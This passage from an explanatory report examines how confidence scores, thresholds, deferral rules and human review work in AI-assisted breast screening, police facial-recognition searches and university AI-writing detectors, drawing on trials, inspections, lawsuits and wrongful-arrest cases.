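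The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that gave more weight to scans that, based on the "normal" tag and the pair of readers, were about equally likely to end up in either group. The result held when they also adjusted for age and breast density, and in other checks. But more than half of the reported benefit depends on this weighting, which can't correct for unrecorded reasons for switching. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

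### Risk of disease and risk of error

The scores in both studies estimate how likely a woman is to have cancer, whereas a confidence score is supposed to estimate how likely the software is to be right.

If a woman has a 1% or 99% risk of cancer, the more likely answer has only a 1% chance of being wrong. That chance is highest, at 50%, when her risk is 50%. Routing by risk of error would therefore send cases in the middle of the risk scale to a person, as in the three-zone version of Chow's rule. MASAI instead assigned a second reader to cases at the top of the scale.

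In screening, the two approaches give similar results because cancer is rare. Even among women with the top 1% of scores, radiologists found cancer in only 28%, so the highest-risk scans were also the most uncertain. The approaches would differ where the target is common. If half of a set of essays were AI-written, the highest-scoring ones might be the clearest cases, and a second reader would be more useful for essays with middling scores.

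A risk score, like a confidence score, can fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy clips in place. Of 18 cancers that screening missed, the software rated only one as elevated risk. It rated eight as low risk, and those scores gave no reason to look again. The surgery or clips may not have caused the low scores, since half of the missed cancers were found on MRI and may not have been visible on a mammogram.

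Most of the measured benefit in PRAIM came from software catching radiologists' errors, whereas confidence signals are usually said to help people catch the software's errors. The alert, which warned radiologists that they might have missed something, led to 204 diagnoses, while radiologists caught 20 cancers in exams the software had placed in the "normal" zone.

Disagreement is a more direct sign of error, because if a radiologist's decision and the software's result conflict, one of them must be wrong. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which used disagreement for routing. Two radiologists read each scan, a third settled any differences, and none of them could see the software's result. If they decided against a recall but the software's result indicated one, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan.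 This adds a safeguard but saves no work, because every case still needs a complete human reading.

### Learning when to defer

A system called CoDoC comes closer to routing by risk of error. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the diagnostic software's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true result, such as a biopsy finding, for past cases. CoDoC estimates whether the software or the clinicians do better at each score.

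Suppose that among past cases scored around 0.3, the software was right 80% of the time and clinicians 90%. CoDoC would send new cases with that score to a clinician. If the software was right 99% of the time at scores around 0.02 and clinicians 97%, CoDoC would accept the software's answer there. CoDoC can also weight missed disease and false alarms differently. Because few cancers occur at any one score, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that one or two unusual cases do not move the boundaries of the zone.

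On records from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than reading by two radiologists, while detecting cancer at the same rate and reducing clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. Changing the threshold can't help if a product's score doesn't separate out the cases in which clinicians do better.

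These results all came from replaying old records. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the setting as "hypothetical". The radiologists in the records had read ordinary scans during routine work, whereas CoDoC would send them difficult ones, and they would know that the software had referred each scan to them.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence scores in medical AI, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. The alert in PRAIM gave radiologists a place on the image to check. A bare notice that a model has abstained gives clinicians nothing specific to check, which may partly explain why it did not help, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be certain.

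Several studies have used stored cases to test routing based on the software's own uncertainty, with mixed results. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* tested a pathway in which software handled the MRI scans it was most certain about and left the rest to radiologists. At the chosen setting, this reduced radiologists' work by 20% at one hospital, 10% at another and not at all at a third.

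*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a similar method on images from inside the digestive tract. When the test images resembled the training images, the software classified the most confident quarter perfectly. When the image resolution changed, accuracy on the most confident quarter fell to 85%, and the software caught only 61% of the abnormal cases in it. The rest would have gone out as confident "normal" results. The 85% accuracy was still well above the 68% for all the images, so an improvement in overall accuracy can hide many missed abnormalities.

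Training a system to defer isn't necessarily better than having it defer when its uncertainty is high. On eye data, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that the two trained methods it tested, which did not include CoDoC, did worse than some simple uncertainty measures and were more sensitive to unfamiliar images. One problem was that a trained method could learn a shortcut, such as deferring whenever an image showed signs of a particular diagnosis.

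The quality of a signal can also affect the cost of review more than accuracy does. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit patient records in a benchmark of 750 cases and sent some of the results to clinicians. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. At that target, a hospital that chose the slightly more accurate agent would pay for 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

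Studies of stored cases can also leave out the cases a caution zone is meant to handle. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* excluded ambiguous cases and those with conflicting readings, and it calls for a prospective study that includes them.

### What other uses lack

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM varied the conditions that may have made routing work, so we can only infer what they were. The most important was probably that a radiologist still read every scan. In MASAI, a cancer with a wrongly low score was read by one radiologist instead of two. In most products that route by score, nobody checks an output above the threshold. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. That is promising, but it was not tested, and the calculation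 cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Researchers had also validated the score before the trial began. Earlier studies had found that 87% to 90% of screening cancers scored 10, which gave good reason to expect a low zone nearly free of visible cancers. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but in MASAI only 7.2% got a 10. The researchers used local scores to set the cut-off for the top 1%, a step that customers skip if they keep a vendor's default threshold.

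The radiologists in MASAI were experienced and willing to overrule the software. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Participants in the face-matching experiments, by contrast, often followed a wrong label. Lång and colleagues warn that even radiologists could come to rely too much on the software as they get used to it.

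When the trial's software produced no score, which happened for 0.7% of women, two radiologists read the scan. In Stripe's sample record of a failed risk check, by contrast, the payment goes through. The researchers checked the cancer detection rate at 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the rate had fallen to three per 1,000.

Perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce is a reliable way to find out who was right. In cancer screening, a biopsy settles most recalled cases, and a cancer registry later shows many of the cancers that screening missed. A teacher has no comparable test for an essay that a detector has flagged. Even in medicine, there may be no agreement on whether the software should have asked for help. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested language models on synthetic patient cases but could not score deferral as right or wrong because no clinically validated standard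 for it was available.

Success with one arrangement doesn't guarantee success with another, even within breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI, where cancer detection rose by 29%, with two other prospective studies. Replacing one of two radiologists with software raised detection by about 4%, and giving software to a single reader in Korea raised it by 14%. The review calculates an average for the three but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

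Invoice processing could meet several of these conditions, since totals are easy to check and a company can measure error rates on its own documents. But usually no one reads the high-scoring invoices. Checking a random sample of them would at least let the company estimate how many errors that zone contains.

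## Police and university records of thresholds and warnings in use

Police forces and universities choose their own settings while under pressure to solve crimes or deal with cheating, and they seldom work under controlled conditions like those of the Swedish breast-screening trial. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents, inspections and lawsuits.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

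British police can search the custody photographs in the Police National Database using a picture of an unknown suspect. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, to show what happened when the council changed the threshold for these searches.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads and said that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the next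 month.

The police inspectorate's later account has different dates. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. In both accounts, the council quickly reversed the change after forces complained.

POST, the UK Parliament's research service for science, counts 252,798 searches of this kind in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left about 8,800 more searches a month without a possible match.

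How much was lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated the false matches and lost only about 7% of the true ones. If the council made a similar change and real searches behaved like the test, true matches would have accounted for at most 15 of the original 56 percentage points, and searches that returned only strangers for at least 41. But police often start with blurred footage, which lowers the scores of true matches too, so the higher threshold probably removed more real leads than this estimate suggests.

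In their complaint, the forces counted the leads they lost but not the false matches they avoided. Even in 2026, inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that these searches had improved their performance. A force notices directly when it loses a lead, but an innocent person suffers most of the harm from a false match, so a force that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

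The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in late 2025. The government's *Summary* of the laboratory's test states that the operational setting finds more than 99% of true matches. In the test, finding that many required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were already much more common for Black and Asian people than for White people.

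The police did not tell the data protection regulator, the ICO, about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### The officers who check the results

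In its defence, the Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that police take no further action until trained officers have carefully reviewed the matches. According to the *Summary*, officers must also look for other evidence before acting on a match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

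Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search of the national database had matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Choudhury had never been there and offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for almost ten hours. He says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard, and that the officers who came to interview him could see he was the wrong man.

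Thames Valley Police, the force that requested the arrest, told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But it denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had compared the pictures themselves and decided that they matched. By the force's own account, the human check took place and failed. This is plausible, because in the face-matching experiments a machine's "same person" label made people more inclined to see a match. The software had also searched millions of faces for one that resembled the burglar's, so the officers were comparing photographs of two people who looked unusually alike.

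*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), by Choudhury's solicitor, lists facts other than the faces that should have raised more doubt: the distance, Choudhury's lack of convictions and the age of the photograph. Police had taken the photograph more than four years before the burglary, and had it only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. An officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise his case for "wider organisational learning", since a review of facial recognition was already under way.

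The score in Choudhury's case is not public, but the score in a Welsh case is. According to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, an account by the claimant's barristers, South Wales Police searched for a stalking suspect on the force's own system. The software ranked the claimant, a Black man, 32nd with a score of 37.3%, well below the 70% that the barristers call a reasonable level. The operator still named him as a possible match. Officers arrested him, searched his home and car and downloaded data from his devices. About 13 hours later, his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and immediately saw that it was someone else. The force accepted a settlement in November 2025.

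The 37.3% that the barristers call a "probability score" can't be the probability that he was the suspect. The 31 candidates above him presumably scored at least as high, so the 32 scores would total more than 1,100%. If the list showed different people, their probabilities couldn't total more than 100%, because at most one of them could be the suspect. His rank and score were still good reasons to reject him, but the operator overrode this warning. A fixed threshold of 70% would have kept him off the list.

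The government had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used these searches. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November. HMICFRS's announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately, but says less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action.

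Training was part of the problem. In a Home Office survey of 779 people who use the database, nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers wrongly thought a match met the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure whether it did. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, so the true figures could be better or worse.

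The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The forces' own audits help explain why. They must audit 1% of their search records, and LBC gives the results for the 43 forces in England and Wales:

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Had no auditor | 7 |
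| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent incomplete figures or none | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they had done the required checks. The November 2025 statement that forces had reported no wrongful arrests was therefore weak evidence that none had occurred.

In the longer term, the Home Office plans to replace the software with the Idemia algorithm, which made no errors at suitable thresholds in the laboratory's test. In December 2025 the department planned to begin operational tests early in 2026, but a year later the algorithm was still on trial. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government expects to make it available to forces in 2027. The government also plans a law that would require independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate, and a regulator that could pause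 its use.

Better software should produce far fewer false matches, but it won't remove the incentive behind the 2024 reversal. The Idemia algorithm also produced false matches when the testers set its threshold low enough. A force that wanted more leads from poor footage could still lower the threshold to get them, unless the new rules prevent it.

### A lead, not an identification

Many American police agencies rely on a written warning instead of a score. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026), which governs searches by a state police intelligence unit, describes each result as only an investigative lead that "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". A result also does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence that police need for an arrest.

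This warning applies equally to strong and weak matches, so, like the standing notices on chatbots, it doesn't help a detective decide which results to doubt. It can protect people only if it makes the detective investigate every match further. Under Indiana's policy, an analyst also compares the faces and should then ask a colleague to review the comparison. If the colleague agrees, the analyst checks the candidate's background against the known facts of the case before sending the lead to the detective.

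A case in North Dakota shows how much the use of a facial recognition match depends on the detective. In 2025, police in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo were looking for a woman who had used stolen identities to take money from banks. Clearview AI's software matched her with Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Lipps's lawsuit and a Fox News report, West Fargo police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police allegedly presented the same match as a positive identification and obtained a warrant.

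US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dismissed all eight charges on 24 December. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. She had a neck tattoo, unlike the woman in the bank footage, and she claims in her lawsuit that her financial records showed she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo and state policies prohibited officers from relying solely on facial recognition, and that the lawsuit also cites vendors' disclaimers. The city of Fargo acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026. Lipps sued that September, and the court has yet to rule on her claims.

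The two departments had the same match, so differences in the software or its score can't explain why only one sought charges. West Fargo police treated the lack of corroboration as a reason to stop.

A Florida lawsuit describes a similar error with a list of candidates. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that in 2023 a police system included Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, among the possible matches for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. Dillon's complaint, filed in June 2026, alleges that the investigating officer treated the result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the arrest warrant application. A witness account might also have helped Dillon, since the suspect was supposedly a regular customer. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

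A casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* cites a local newspaper's account that the software reported the match with "100 percent certainty". Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. A police officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had conspired with him to produce false documents.

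The Reno police had no policy on facial recognition, so the officer had no warning to heed. He testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that a match of this kind required corroboration. He seems to have treated good evidence of a mistake as evidence of a conspiracy because of the certainty attributed to the software.

A court has now given the usual warning some legal weight. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's policy allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more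 than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity from the lawsuit.

The ruling only lets the case continue, and Osorio still has to prove his allegations. But if other courts follow it, officers and their employers will face more liability for acting on a false match, which could change their behaviour more than another warning in capital letters would.

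### Counting the failures

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US research group, had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition in the United States by September 2026. The real number is probably higher, because people can't attribute an arrest to the software unless they discover that police used it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording its use. For *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Wilding (2026) spoke to two solicitors in Britain with other wrongful arrest claims in progress.

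No such list can show how often the checks fail. Suppose officers receive 1,000 false matches and correctly reject 990 of them. The other ten might lead to arrests, lawsuits and news reports, while the 990 would leave few records. Ten arrests could also result if officers received only 20 false matches and rejected half, but the checks would be far worse. To tell these cases apart, police would have to record every match they rejected and later find out whether each rejection was correct. West Fargo's decision not to pursue Lipps is a rare documented example of a check that worked, and it became public only because Fargo made the opposite decision.

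The record is much better for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct (more than 99%). The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, from more than three million faces scanned in a year. These figures come from the force itself, but they are more informative than a list of failures because they include the number of faces scanned.

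The threshold for live facial recognition has moved in the opposite direction from the national database's. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police raised its minimum from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, in line with the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation. South Wales Police uses the same threshold and requires a full written rationale for lowering it. Live alerts are also easier to check because the person is standing in front of the officer.

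A correct alert can lead to a wrongful arrest. *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police wrongfully arrested and handcuffed a 59-year-old man in Harlesden after a camera flagged him over a £300 furniture theft. An alert counts as correct if the camera image and the watchlist picture show the same face, even if police put the wrong person on the watchlist.

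### AI-writing scores as evidence

A high AI-writing score is harder for a university to check than a face match is for a detective. Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, but a student accused of using AI has no equivalent alibi. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay can help, but a student without drafts may still be innocent.

In August 2023, four months after Turnitin launched its AI detector, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee decided to switch it off. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and it calculated in its announcement that, at Turnitin's stated false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. It also complained that Turnitin did not explain in detail how the detector reached its results.

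Turnitin defends its detector by citing its low false positive rate and its advice not to act on the score alone. As with face searches, how much a flag proves depends on the base rate. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers were AI-written, it would flag 6,000 correctly and 675 wrongly, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If only 1% were AI-written, it would flag 600 correctly and about 740 wrongly, and most of the flagged students would be innocent. In the first case, a flag is a useful reason to look more closely at a paper, but poor proof of misconduct.

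The rate can also vary between groups of students. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. They report that the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made far fewer errors on essays by American schoolchildren. A university with many foreign students therefore can't assume that a low overall rate applies to them.

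The Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's detector on a large scale. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript showed her results as withheld while she was applying for jobs.

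The university told the ABC the figures were substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. If the university followed that rule, no student was found guilty on the score alone, but a score could still lead to an investigation in which the student had to prove who had written the essay. The detector's error rate can't be calculated from the dismissals, because a university may clear a student who did use AI for lack of evidence, or punish one who did not.
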